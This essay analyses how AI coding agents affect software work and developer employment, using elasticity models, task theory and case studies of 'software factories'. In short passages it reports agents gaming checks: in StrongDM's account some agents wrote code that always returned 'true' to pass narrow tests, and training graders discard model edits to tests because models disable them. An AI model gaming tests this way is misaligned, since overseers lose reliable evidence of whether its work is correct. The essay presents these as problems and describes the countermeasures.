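The argument about deciding shows that people will keep making decisions, but those people need not be developers. If AI can turn "refund what she paid for that shirt" into sound software, the remaining decision is how generous to be, which the shop owner can make without knowing any code. She also doesn't need to look for harder decisions about software, because her shop competes on its clothes.

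They also cite the study by Demirer and colleagues, in which agents increased lines of code about eightfold but raised releases by only 30%. That gap shows that human work limited output in 2025, but not that it will do so however capable models become. The gap was already narrower at the pull-request stage for agents that open pull requests themselves.

### Vibe coding and agentic engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company can't ship serious software by hiring vibe coders in place of engineers, even though people without software skills already build apps. They distinguish vibe coding from agentic engineering, the name many professionals now use for their own work with agents, though the two are ends of a spectrum. A vibe coder leaves the agent unsupervised and notices only visible faults, whereas an agentic engineer stays in control of the result.

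They support this with SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that open-source developers volunteered to log. Vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of changes written by people alone. Volunteers may not be typical, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, and people who vibe code may also be less skilled or work on less important projects.

A designer objected in the comments on the blog AI as Normal Technology. The designer ships small working tools without reading their code, but tests their behaviour closely and rejects what doesn't meet the requirements. The designer argued that if the barrier was always judgement rather than programming syntax, then software will come from whoever understands the problem, engineer or not. Another reader replied that understanding a problem and knowing how to build a solution are different kinds of judgement. Knowing all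 about washing clothes, the reader said, doesn't enable anyone to build a washing machine, even with an excellent 3D printer.

The designer accepted this for large systems, and said the method fails where faults are hard to see, as in security, damaged data or several people using a program at once. But hosting and login services now make many technical decisions for the people who build on them, so non-engineers can safely build a growing range of software. That seems right, and the shop owner is a good example. She can check a refund herself, and a payment service can store the card details so that her agent never handles them.

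### What Brooks did and didn't rule out

Narayanan and Kapoor use an argument from Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* (1986) to explain why deciding what to build is hard. Brooks divided the difficulties of making software into accidental ones, which come from tools such as slow computers and clumsy languages, and essential ones, which come from the problem itself. The essential work is figuring out precisely how the data, rules and exceptions fit together. Some of this complexity is arbitrary, because a program has to fit systems that other people designed, such as a payment company's. The complexity also keeps growing, because people find new uses for successful software.

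He then calculated that eliminating accidental work can't make developers ten times as productive unless it takes up more than nine tenths of all effort. The bottleneck formula gives the same threshold: 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. High-level languages had already removed much of the accidental work, raising productivity at least fivefold by most estimates, so he expected no single invention to bring a tenfold gain within a decade. He thought the hardest part of the job was deciding precisely what to build, because clients usually don't know what they want and can't specify it completely until they have tried some versions.

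Brooks also doubted that AI would bring a tenfold gain. He did expect "expert systems", which applied rules collected from specialists, to help beginners by passing on the best programmers' experience. But he was judging the AI of the 1980s, and his arithmetic doesn't limit a tool that makes some of the decisions itself, as language models do.

Brooks accepted that computers could write programs from a statement of the problem in a few fields, such as sorting, where problems had few parameters, many known solutions and clear rules for choosing among them. He found it hard to imagine how anyone could extend this to ordinary software. Language models now write many ordinary programs this way, though they still do best on kinds of software that people have written many times before.

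He also recommended building quick prototypes so that clients could find out what they wanted. Agents make these prototypes much faster to build, so they speed up part of the work he called essential.

### The gap as a training problem

Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize think AI can't yet do the remaining human work mostly because the training data for it is missing. In 2025 they pointed out that models already beat most engineers at narrow coding tasks, yet engineers had to supervise agents very closely. They compare this shortage of data to training GPT-4 on only the text available in digital form in 1980, which would have been too little to learn from however much computing power the developers had.

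Erdil and colleagues propose first training a model on recordings of professionals at work, so that it succeeds often enough to learn from its successes. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts a task many times in a simulated workplace, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The simulated workplaces of 2025 were crude, and Erdil and colleagues compare training in them to learning software engineering without internet access and without ever working with more than two people at once. They expect models trained in richer ones to become general enough to learn on the job. Mechanize sells such training environments, so it profits if others accept this diagnosis.

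The hard part of automating the remaining work is grading it. *Harness Engineering is not Enough* (Horthy, 2026) describes training exercises that work like SWE-bench tasks, with hidden tests and a reward of one or zero. The grader also discards any changes the model made to the tests, because models sometimes disable tests to make them pass. A patch that fixes a single discount can earn the same reward as one that repairs the rounding rule behind the error, and the problems from clumsy code appear months later, when they are hard to trace to the decision that caused them.

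PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* says, citing *SlopCodeBench*, that the quality of a design depends on what someone will ask for next, which nobody knows in advance.

A trainer can avoid much of this problem by using old projects, where the later requests are already on record. The model receives the requests one at a time, so its grade at request 20 reflects the design it chose at request 1. PostHog reports that Horthy himself suggests grading code this way, and Cuadron and Gupta already test agents like this, with chains of 20 requests. When their agents' code was correct, it was nearly as good a base for later work as human code, so poor design may be a smaller obstacle than Horthy thinks, at least over 20 requests.

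Training an agent to draw unstated wishes out of a customer is harder, because the simulated customer has to be as vague and inconsistent as a real one. Progress still seems likely, since a trainer could grade the agent against a private list like the one in the employer's test.

But better training would not remove every obstacle. A trainer can usefully spend weeks grading one old project because the model keeps using what it learned, while a company needs to know today whether today's change is safe. Training also does not give a court someone to hold responsible.

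### Three reasons a person still does the work

A person may still do a software task because AI can't do it, because AI can do it but nobody can easily tell when it has made a mistake, or because the law or a customer requires a human to be accountable for it. Erdil and colleagues focus on what AI can't do, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on who is accountable for the result. Both explanations can be right for different tasks in the same programmer's job.

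When AI can't do a task, the cause may be missing ability or missing information. PostHog argues that agents make poor design decisions partly because they receive a finished specification and no information about how people use the product. In its own work, 63% of changed lines are in existing files and 40% of commits are fixes, so the most useful information often comes from the running software. PostHog sells tools that collect such information, but a firm can easily test the claim by giving its agent sales records and complaints and seeing whether the agent's decisions improve.

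Some knowledge may be impossible to write down. Frattini and colleagues asked four senior people in industry about a future in which "engines" build and update software directly from customers' requests. Three rated its plausibility five out of five. The fourth, who leads AI engineering at a car company, rated it two, citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. But plausibility meant only that the scenario might happen, and three of the four had jobs in AI.

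### What a check costs

When there is no cheap way to check an agent's work, whether to pay for a developer's review depends partly on how much mistakes cost. Suppose an agent gets one change in 20 wrong, and a developer's review costs £50 per change and catches 80% of the mistakes. Reviewing 100 changes costs £5,000 and catches four of the five mistakes, or £1,250 per mistake caught. The review is worth paying for if a typical mistake would cost the company more than that.

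Now suppose a better model gets only one change in 200 wrong. The same review then costs £12,500 for each mistake it stops. Human review can therefore become uneconomic as models make fewer mistakes, even if nobody invents a better way to check. But the firm has to know the error rate first, and estimating the rate of rare disasters takes far more trials than most firms run.

People also have less work to do when an agent's output is easier to check. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, proposes that a team give agents only as much autonomy as it can easily and reliably verify. An agent can work unattended if the check is quick, runs often and is hard to fake. His example, from Horthy, is an agent that fixes one kind of untidy code each night and opens one short pull request. Osmani would keep people reading the code that logs customers in or charges them, because a mistake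 there is serious and the tests may miss it.

### Teams that ship code nobody has read

A few companies have gone further and built "software factories", in which agents take requests from a queue, then build, test and release the software. If no person reads the code, the factory is called "dark" or "lights-off", after real factories where robots work without lighting.

StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can use a company's systems, has published the fullest account of a software factory. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team, founded in July 2025, whose rules forbid people to write or review code. Early on, some of the AI agents passed narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true" and did nothing useful.

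To address this, the team wrote scenarios that describe what a user would do from start to finish, and often stored them away from the code so that agents couldn't tailor their work to them. A language model then judges how often the software would probably satisfy the user. The team also had agents build working imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Google Drive. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

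Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises the objection that a judge built on the same technology may share the builder's blind spots. This is a serious worry, because Cuadron and Gupta's AI reviewers barely beat guessing. But StrongDM's judges have an easier task, because they watch what the software does instead of looking for faults in its code. The method also depends on people thinking of the right scenarios. If nobody thinks of a connection failing halfway through a refund, no judge will see how the software handles it.

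Three software experts at StrongDM still write the specifications, choose the scenarios, design the system and watch the scores, so the factory has automated coding and code review but not the programmer's whole job. McCarthy's account is good evidence that such a factory can be built, but weak evidence that it works well, because it doesn't include the number of faults or outages.

The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, puts that at $20,000 a month and says the cost makes the method far less interesting to him. That monthly figure is over 20 times what the customer-support company in He and colleagues' study was spending per developer on Claude Code in April 2026.

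Horthy tried a dark factory too and gave it up. His company, HumanLayer, stopped reading its code in July 2025. Later something broke that the agents couldn't fix, even with careful prompting, and he had to search through code that nobody had read for three months while the site was down and users were angry. HumanLayer now reviews the product idea, architecture and detailed program design before an agent starts, and reads the code afterwards. Small changes still go straight to the agent.

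Horthy thinks models have since improved greatly at one-off problems but not much at keeping a codebase in good order, though he admits he can't prove it. His company also has a stake in the answer. In Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, he describes wanting to build a "GitHub" for the plans that teams make before they produce code. His trial used models from 2025, so a team starting now might get further before getting stuck. Still, the failure shows a risk that averages hide. A factory may go for months without needing a person who can read code, then need one urgently when nobody knows the code anymore.

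Most companies sit between these two. PostHog's agents write about 70% of its pull requests, and people skim at least 80% of those.

### Developers who have stopped reading

Individual developers are moving in the same direction. Robert C. Martin, author of *Clean Code*, wrote in July 2026 that he reads none of his agents' code because that is the only way to benefit from their speed. He relies on tests and quality measures instead. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) reports that Martin has since retreated somewhat from this position. Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but then reflected that reading code had never reliably ensured correctness either, because reviewers miss faults.

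Osmani used to advise people to review every generated line. He withdrew that advice in *The Code Nobody Reads* in September 2026, but he still says that every change needs some form of review and that a person must own the decision to ship it.

Ewerlöf (2026) thinks this goes too far. In *Coding is NOT solved*, he argues that writing code has become cheap, but that maintenance, security and reliability make up most of the cost of software, and that people who don't read AI's output tend to be the most confident in it. He lists the kinds of program whose code doesn't strictly need to be read: personal tools, prototypes, throwaway automation whose results are easy to check, and software built to attack others. He says most paid developers work in fields like health care, finance and aviation, where a mistake can lose money or kill people.

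The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Ewerlöf accepts that people don't have to read a prototype's code, and Osmani wants people to check billing code. They disagree mainly about how much software is low-risk. That share may change because, as Ewerlöf points out, the risk of a mistake depends on how well a team can contain it and how soon the team notices it.

Willison, an experienced developer, writes in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026) that he no longer reviews every line of code, even in software that other people rely on, though he never decided to stop. He compares this to using a service from another team in a big company, whose code he would read only if something went wrong. But Claude Code, unlike a team, has no reputation to protect. He adds that each time unread code turns out fine, he becomes more likely to trust it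 at the wrong moment.

Anthropic relies heavily on automated checks. Boris Cherny, quoted by Willison (2026), says Claude's production code should meet a higher standard than a person's. The checks he lists include daily automated bug hunts, security reviews and end-to-end tests. Without them, he says, a team can end up with "a mess that is hard to maintain". People who understand software had to build those checks, and someone has to keep them up to date.

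### Who answers when it fails

Ewerlöf's strongest point is that a person has to be accountable, because nobody can fine an AI system or send it to prison. He also thinks people can't be responsible for what they don't understand.

The need for an accountable person is easier to defend than the need for that person to read code. The shop owner already answers to her customers for their refunds, though she has never read the app's code. People often answer for things they don't fully understand, relying on tests, contracts, insurance or an expert's opinion. So accountability keeps a developer in work only where the law, a customer or an insurer insists on someone with technical knowledge, or where the accountable person wants such a person for protection.

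Existing law is also a weaker barrier than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They believe that liability law and industry-specific rules already provide much of that barrier. But according to Stanford Law School's post, liability, licensing and warranties all developed on the assumption that someone had looked at the software. If an access system fails because of a fault that nobody saw, it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller should pay. Sellers still use nearly the same "as is" disclaimers, so they can ship unread code without promising anything more.

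Developers might no longer have to answer for software if sellers offered a warranty based on how well it performs in tests. A Stanford Law School post found in February 2026 that nobody had done so, partly because insurers had no category for such software. A long record of few failures would give insurers data for setting prices. Lawmakers could instead require a qualified person to approve certain changes, and better models would then not reduce the hours spent on those approvals.

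Voluntary restraint looks less dependable. Narayanan and Kapoor think that unsupervised agents rarely delete databases and that such incidents teach developers to be careful. But at the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% under an ordinary productivity target, and there was no visible harm to discourage the change.

Some of the accountable people may work for other companies. Frattini and colleagues imagine a few companies that maintain software engines for everyone else. If their engineers only improve the engine, a shop that uses it has fully automated its software work, because it relies on those engineers no more than on the people who write compilers. If an engineer steps in whenever the shop's refunds fail, the shop still relies on a developer, though it no longer employs one.

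### Classifying the hours that are left

An employer can sort each remaining task with a few questions, taken in this order.

1. Can AI do it? Give the agent ten past examples with everything the person knew at the time, and have someone compare the results without knowing who produced which. If the agent does worse, AI can't do the task yet.
2. If it does as well, how would anyone know when it fails? Compare the cost of checking with the cost of an unnoticed mistake. If a good check takes a developer nearly as long as the task, the lack of a cheap check is what keeps her there.
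3. If a cheap check exists, who would object if no person approved the work? Name the law, the contract or the customer. Then find out whether they want a person who can read code or just a person.
4. If nobody would object, the company is probably keeping the task out of habit.

For the 30 hours of skilled work on the refund feature, the answers might look like this:

| Task | Hours | Why a person does it | What could change that |
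|---|---|---|---|
| Finding awkward cases and designing the records | 8 | AI can't do it reliably | Training with simulated customers; access to sales records |
| Instructing the agent | 3 | AI can't: it doesn't know the shop | Access to the shop's records and past decisions |
| Reviewing code and tests | 9 | No cheap check | Scenarios run against an imitation payment service; fewer mistakes |
| Release and routine maintenance | 7 | No cheap check | Gradual release; automatic undo |
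| Approving changes that move money | 1 | The payment company wants a named developer | A contract that accepts a warranty instead |
| Repairing faults found later | 2 | AI can't: it missed its own mistakes | Better models; earlier checks |

If AI learned to do everything it now can't, the 13 hours in those rows would disappear and 17 would remain. Easier checking alone would remove 16 hours and leave 14. At a bank, the people who approve changes might account for far more of the hours, and neither improvement would remove those hours.

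A task can also stay with a human for more than one reason. Once an agent can get the owner to describe the awkward cases, someone still has to notice when it has missed one, so some of those eight hours may move from "AI can't" to "no cheap check" before they disappear. The employer should therefore repeat the questions whenever the agent gets a new model, starting with the tasks AI failed at last time.

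## Working out the effect on the number of jobs

With an agent, the refund feature takes a team 35 hours instead of 40, so each feature needs less developer time. But the number of developers employed also depends on how many features people order once features are cheaper. If orders grow enough to outweigh the hours saved per feature, the number of jobs rises.

### Cheaper software, more software

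The demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose 100 developers build all the software in a small country, and AI lets each of them build 1.5 times as much. Each program then takes two thirds as much work. If prices fall in line with costs, its price also falls by a third, and the elasticity determines how many developers the country needs.

| Demand elasticity | Software bought, compared with before | Developers needed |
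|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 times | 82 |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 100 |
| 2 | 2.25 times | 150 |

If productivity rises by a factor of *g* and the elasticity is *e*, the price falls to 1/*g* of its old level and purchases rise by a factor of *g*^*e*. Each developer now produces *g* times as much, so the number of jobs is multiplied by *g*^*e* ÷ *g*, or *g*^(*e* − 1). Jobs grow if the elasticity is above one and shrink if it is below one. A larger productivity gain makes the change larger but doesn't reverse its direction. After a tenfold gain, a country that started with 100 developers would need 32 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1,000 at an elasticity of 2.

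People often call the job-creating case the Jevons paradox, after the economist who wrote about coal in 1865. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that as steam engines came to need less coal for the same work, so many new uses became worthwhile that total coal consumption soared. In programming, the developer's time corresponds to the coal.

The paradox is possible but not guaranteed. Crane and Soto (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, set out both cases for coders in *AI and Coder Employment* and write that beforehand "it is not clear which world we live in".

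### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if prices follow costs, pay stays the same and the only thing AI changes about software is how much work it takes. The table shows the effect of relaxing these assumptions one at a time, again for 100 developers who become 1.5 times as productive.

| Assumption | Developers needed, elasticity 0.5 | Developers needed, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
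| Prices follow costs and pay is fixed | 82 | 150 |
| The price falls by a sixth instead of a third | 73 | 96 |
| Pay adjusts, and 1% higher pay attracts 2% more developers | 85 | 122 |
| Software also improves, so customers want 20% more at any price | 98 | 180 |

The price might fall by only a sixth if sellers kept half of the saving as profit, or if developers' pay made up only half of the price and the rest went on things like sales staff, servers and support. Jobs would then shrink slightly even at an elasticity of 2, and would grow only if the elasticity exceeded about 2.2. An employer or forecaster who hears that demand for software is "elastic" should therefore ask how much of the saving reaches customers.

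Changes in pay make both job gains and job losses smaller. At an elasticity of 2, companies compete for developers and pay rises by about 11%, which makes software more expensive and cuts the job gain by more than half. At an elasticity of 0.5, pay falls by about 8%, and somewhat fewer people lose their jobs than if pay had stayed the same.

Software also differs from coal because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. A payroll company that spends less on development doesn't need to lower prices for its existing customers unless a rival does. So the formula fits new programs and features, which somebody has to pay developers to build, better than copies of old ones.

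A single company usually faces a higher elasticity than the market as a whole, because it can take customers from its rivals. Raymond and Dillon (2026) warn about this in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, their study of firms that adopted GitHub Copilot. If those firms expand at their competitors' expense, the effect on jobs is worse across the whole market than at the firms themselves.

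Demand also takes time to respond. Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to be elastic in the long run, once businesses have adapted and developed new products. Developers could therefore lose jobs for a few years even if the occupation later grows.

### The last hours of human work

Another assumption of the formula *g*^(*e* − 1) is that AI is free and always leaves some work for people. To drop it, let *h* be the human work that remains in a piece of software, as a share of the human work it took before AI. Let *c* be the cost of the AI on the same scale, so that *c* = 0.1 means the AI costs a tenth of what the developers used to cost. If prices still follow costs, the price is now *h* + *c*, people buy (*h* + *c*)^(−*e*) times as much software, and each piece needs *h* units of human work. The number of jobs is therefore

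*h* × (*h* + *c*)^(−*e*),

compared with 1 before AI. The table shows the result when *c* = 0.1.

| Human work left (*h*) | Price | Jobs, elasticity 0.5 | Jobs, elasticity 1 | Jobs, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At an elasticity of 0.5 or 1, jobs fall throughout. At an elasticity of 2, they fall a little, rise to two and a half times their original level, and then collapse. The small initial fall occurs because the AI saves a tenth of the developers' work but costs as much as the work it saves, so software doesn't get cheaper.

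The collapse happens because the price can't fall below the cost of the AI. When the human share falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the price drops by two thirds and people buy nine times as much software, which more than makes up for the lost work. When it falls from 0.1 to 0.01, each program needs a tenth of the human work it did, but the price only falls from 0.2 to 0.11, so people buy only 3.3 times as much. For any elasticity *e* above one, the number of jobs peaks when the human share *h* equals *c* ÷ (*e* − 1), where *c* is the cost of the AI. An occupation can therefore grow for years as AI takes over more of its work and then shrink quickly, without any change in how customers respond to price.

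The peak moves if AI gets cheaper. With *c* = 0.01 and an elasticity of 2, a human share of 0.01 gives 25 times as many jobs as before, instead of 0.83 times. But that result requires people to buy 2,500 times as much software, so assuming a constant elasticity can make a forecast badly wrong.

A legal or contractual requirement for human approval would matter a great deal here. In the refund example, approving changes that move money took one of the original 40 hours. If that were the only hour of human work left, *h* would be 0.025. With *c* = 0.1 and an elasticity of 2, there would be 1.6 times as many jobs as before AI, nearly all of them spent on approvals. With an elasticity of 0.5, there would be only 7% as many jobs as before AI.

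Developers' share of what customers pay falls even while the number of developers grows. At an elasticity of 2, their share is 83% when *h* is 0.5, 50% when *h* is 0.1 and 9% when *h* is 0.01. In the whole-economy model in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), labour's share of output also falls steadily as machines take over more tasks.

Employers also have more reason to automate the last task in a job than any earlier one. Imas imagines a task that would cost $10 million to automate. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the company still has to employ her, but if it is the only task left, the company saves her whole salary. Imas concludes that truck drivers, whose job consists mostly of one task, are in more danger than management consultants, whose many tasks AI can partly do. A commenter on the essay argued that office jobs may disappear very suddenly, because once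 other firms have found out how to automate 19 of the 20 tasks, the last one becomes worth the investment.

### Tasks lost and tasks gained

The idea of a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which machines take over, comes from a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Restrepo's review of the research, *Automation* (2023), describes two opposing effects. The displacement effect is that people lose the tasks machines take over. The productivity effect is that production becomes cheaper, which raises demand for the work people still do. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) summarises a later version of the model that adds a third effect, the creation of new tasks at which people are better than machines.

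In the team's log for the refund feature, the agent cut coding from 14 hours to 3, which is displacement. The feature costs less, so the owner may order another one, which is the productivity effect. Developers also spend four more hours on testing and review and two more on repairs, but this is more extra work than new tasks. StrongDM has a clearer example of a new task. Its developers write scenarios for judging software whose code nobody has read, which hardly anyone did for a living a few years ago.

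Raymond and Dillon similarly divide AI's effect on software companies into changes in how much software a firm produces, which roles and levels of seniority do each task, and how much work each existing task takes. They measured only the net effect. Firms that adopted Copilot early because of the timing of their contract reviews cut their technical hiring by 29%.

Some occupations have survived by changing tasks. Freund and Mann (2025) point out that many weavers kept working after the power loom arrived, but spent their time fixing mechanical problems and coordinating several looms. A developer who supervises four agents is in a similar position, at least until the agents can work without supervision.

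### When one weak task limits the rest

Tasks in software are closely connected. A refund button with excellent code is useless if the refund policy is wrong. The basic task model leaves this out, because it assumes that automating one task has no effect on the value of the others. In Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the qualities of all the steps multiply. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* applies the theory to AI.

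Suppose a developer spends 40 hours on a feature, eight on each of five tasks. Let the quality of each task be proportional to the time she spends on it, with eight hours giving a quality of 1. The value of the feature is the five qualities multiplied together, which is also 1. Now AI takes over one task and does it as well as she did. She has ten hours for each of the other four, so their quality rises to 1.25, and the feature's value rises to 1.25⁴, or about 2.44. If the AI did its task at only 0.41 of her quality, the feature's value would still be about 1.

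Gans and Goldfarb call this mechanism "focus". It explains how AI can make a developer more valuable by taking over part of her job, and why the share of her tasks that AI can do is a misleading measure of the share of her job at risk. The size of the gain depends on the assumption that extra time always improves quality in proportion, which is often false. A developer who spends ten hours instead of eight asking the shop owner about refunds probably won't understand them 25% better. If extra time adds little, the gain comes mostly from finishing sooner, and the number of jobs again depends on demand.

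The evidence on software is consistent with weak links. In their study of GitHub developers, Demirer and colleagues estimated that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at later stages. That keeps the human share of the work well above zero for now, but the share could fall if agents also do the later stages, because that would remove the weak link.

### Steps that AI takes over together

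AI may also take over tasks in groups. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. When AI does several steps in a row (a "chain"), a person checks its output only at the end. A longer chain is more likely to contain a mistake, but it still needs only one check.

Suppose the refund feature has three steps: writing the refund rules, connecting them to the payment company, and building the staff screen. The AI gets the first and last steps right 90% of the time each, and its running cost is negligible. A developer takes three hours to check the AI's work, whether it covers one step or all three, and she catches any failure. The AI then redoes the work she checked. If she makes the connection herself in two hours, she has to check the first and last steps separately, and the feature takes her 8.7 hours on average. If the AI does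 all three steps and she checks only at the end, the feature takes her 7.4 hours on average, even if the AI gets the connection right only half the time.

The company would then give the connection to the AI, although the developer is much better at it. Considered on its own, the connection would take her two hours to make, or six hours to check if the AI made it. Lists of tasks that AI does better than people can therefore leave out tasks that companies will automate.

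The model also predicts sudden changes. In the example, the developer's hours are the same whether the AI succeeds at the connection 10% or 40% of the time, because she still does it herself. Above about 43%, the company switches to the AI, and by 90% her hours have fallen to 4.1. Jobs could therefore look safe through several generations of AI models and then change with the next one.

Demirer, Horton and their co-authors tested the theory on data about which tasks people give to Claude. AI steps came in consecutive runs far more often than chance would produce, and AI was more likely to do a given step if it also did the neighbouring ones. The order of the steps came partly from a language model, but the results also held for business processes whose order practitioners had written down. Companies already seem to use AI for runs of steps, but these results don't show how many jobs a longer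 chain removes.

### Losing the easy part or the hard part

The effect on jobs also depends on who can still do the work. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two office jobs that computers transformed, accounting clerk and inventory clerk. Computers took over the simpler parts of the accounting clerk's job, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problem-solving. They took over skilled parts of the inventory clerk's job, such as working out prices, and left counting and stocking.

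| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

When only the hard tasks remain, fewer people qualify, so inflation-adjusted pay rises and employment falls. If the easy tasks remain instead, more people can enter the occupation, which lowers pay and raises employment. Autor and Thompson found this relationship across 303 occupations. Their model assumes a demand elasticity above one, and they acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because companies already had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

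The result for developers depends on which part of the job you consider hard. If AI writes the code and leaves people to design systems and find obscure faults, the job becomes more like accounting, with better pay and fewer people who can do it. This fits Raymond and Dillon's finding that firms started to hire experienced engineers with longer careers and more advanced degrees. But if the hard part was knowing a programming language, AI opens the job to more people. In Quispe and Xu's data, developers who had worked in few languages started using two to three times as many new languages after adopting Claude Code as equally active developers who had worked in many.

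Both could happen at once if the job splits in two. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that the effect of AI depends on how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of a job, since employers pay for jobs, not tasks. Writing tests is fairly easy to separate, but deciding how to store refunds isn't, because whoever does it has to know why the accountant needs the original sale. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, adds that a machine splits a job if the machine's connections to the rest of the work are standardised, and can widen the job if its operator needs to know the context. He also finds that keeping a senior job intact can eliminate the job of the junior who used to do the automated task.

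### How elastic is the demand for software?

The effect of rising productivity on the number of programming jobs depends on the elasticity of demand for software. Economists have published few direct estimates of it, and the usual evidence is a comparison of growth rates. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, calculates that US software output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew by about 9.3% a year, after adjusting for price changes. Bessen concludes that demand is elastic enough for rising productivity to have created jobs.

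Dividing 9.3 by 6.0 gives an elasticity of about 1.5, but only if prices fell as fast as productivity rose and nothing else raised demand. Rising incomes, cheaper computers and excitement about AI probably raised it too. If people would have bought 3% more software each year at unchanged prices, lower prices account for 6.3 points of the growth, and the elasticity is about 1.05. If they would have bought 4% more, it is about 0.9. If developers become 1.5 times as productive, these three elasticities imply 22% more developers, 2% more and 4% fewer. Bessen's figures are good evidence that demand has kept up with productivity so far, but they can't establish that lower prices were the reason.

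Narayanan and Kapoor also think the demand for software is highly elastic. They contrast it with the demand for food, where mechanisation destroyed most farm jobs because people can eat only so much. They write that the amount of software has grown a millionfold and that a modern car runs on something like a hundred million lines of code. This growth shows that people can find uses for an enormous amount of software, but it is weaker evidence that demand responds to price, since most of that code would be useless without the computers that became cheap over the same period.

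Bessen points out that automation removed most of the labour from making cloth in the nineteenth century, yet textile jobs grew for over a century because people bought so much more cloth. By the middle of the twentieth century people had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts sold little more. He thinks software jobs could also decline if people stopped wanting new or better products, or if software no longer needed human labour, though he expects neither soon. The formula *g*^(*e* − 1) doesn't allow for this change in demand because it treats the elasticity as constant. If the elasticity starts at 2 and falls below 1 as needs are met, jobs rise and then fall even if AI never automates all of the work.

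*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for a Jevons effect on jobs: demand for the occupation's work has to respond strongly to price, and AI must not be able to easily replace the people who do it. The collapse at the bottom of the table happens because the second condition fails, while much of the optimism about developers focuses on the first.

Elasticity surely differs between kinds of software. A company needs only one payroll system, however cheap they get, but a small shop that could never afford its own app might order one at a tenth of the price. A business owner writing in Fortune (2026) expects large software companies to keep shrinking their teams, because ten people can now ship what twenty did, and expects small firms and departments inside big companies to start hiring developers for the first time. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most software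 engineers already work outside the software industry. Crane and Soto found that about 40% of American coders work for firms that do contract programming and related services, so demand from these firms' customers may affect the total number of jobs more than demand from Silicon Valley does.

### More software, and who is building it

People have certainly built more software since Claude Code first appeared in February 2025. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026) compares public measures from before and after that date. The number of new Python packages (reusable pieces of code that developers publish) grew by 26% a year before ChatGPT, by 1% a year in the two years after it, and has grown by 23% a year since February 2025. For Rust packages, the growth rates were 39%, 19% and 123%. In the first quarter of 2026, developers uploaded changes to GitHub 80% more often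 than a year earlier, compared with a usual annual rise of 15%.

These figures include spam, abandoned experiments and work that people have merely made public, and Malo and colleagues don't claim that agents caused the rise. People are building more, but Demirer and colleagues found no growth in the total use of new apps. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi's study of 500 companies that use the code editor Cursor, finds that better AI leads to greater demand for AI. However, Cursor published the study, and companies can use more AI without wanting more software.

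A project can produce a lot of code quickly and still be far from finished. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, a group called Craft set up 12 open-source programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop, Word and Excel. In 12 days of public work the programs grew to 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61% of the changes credited an AI. In its own roadmaps, the group rated the programs a median of 50% ready for real work.

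Existing software also makes new software cheaper. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) models this feedback loop. Developers build faster when they can reuse more and better packages, and the lower costs lead to more software, which lowers costs again. The model assumes that humans remain essential. Malo and colleagues note that it also predicts AI could weaken the supply of open-source code, because people who use that code through an AI give its maintainers less feedback and reward.

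So who is doing the extra building? The shift that matters most for software companies would be customers making their own tools. Malo and colleagues found mixed evidence of this:

- In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 32% said that their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because its own staff could make what they needed with coding agents.
- Of 13,338 people in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey who build software in-house, 77% made small scripts and 63% made tools for their team. Only 18.6% were replacing a paid supplier.
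- In US national accounts, packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%.

The change can easily go unrecorded in the national accounts, which value in-house software by what firms pay the developers who write it. If a team builds three times as much on the same salaries, the accounts show no growth. The saving from deciding against one purchase can also be very small. Judging by the figures as a whole, customers seem to build a good deal of software they would never have bought, and some that they would have.

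### Building or buying

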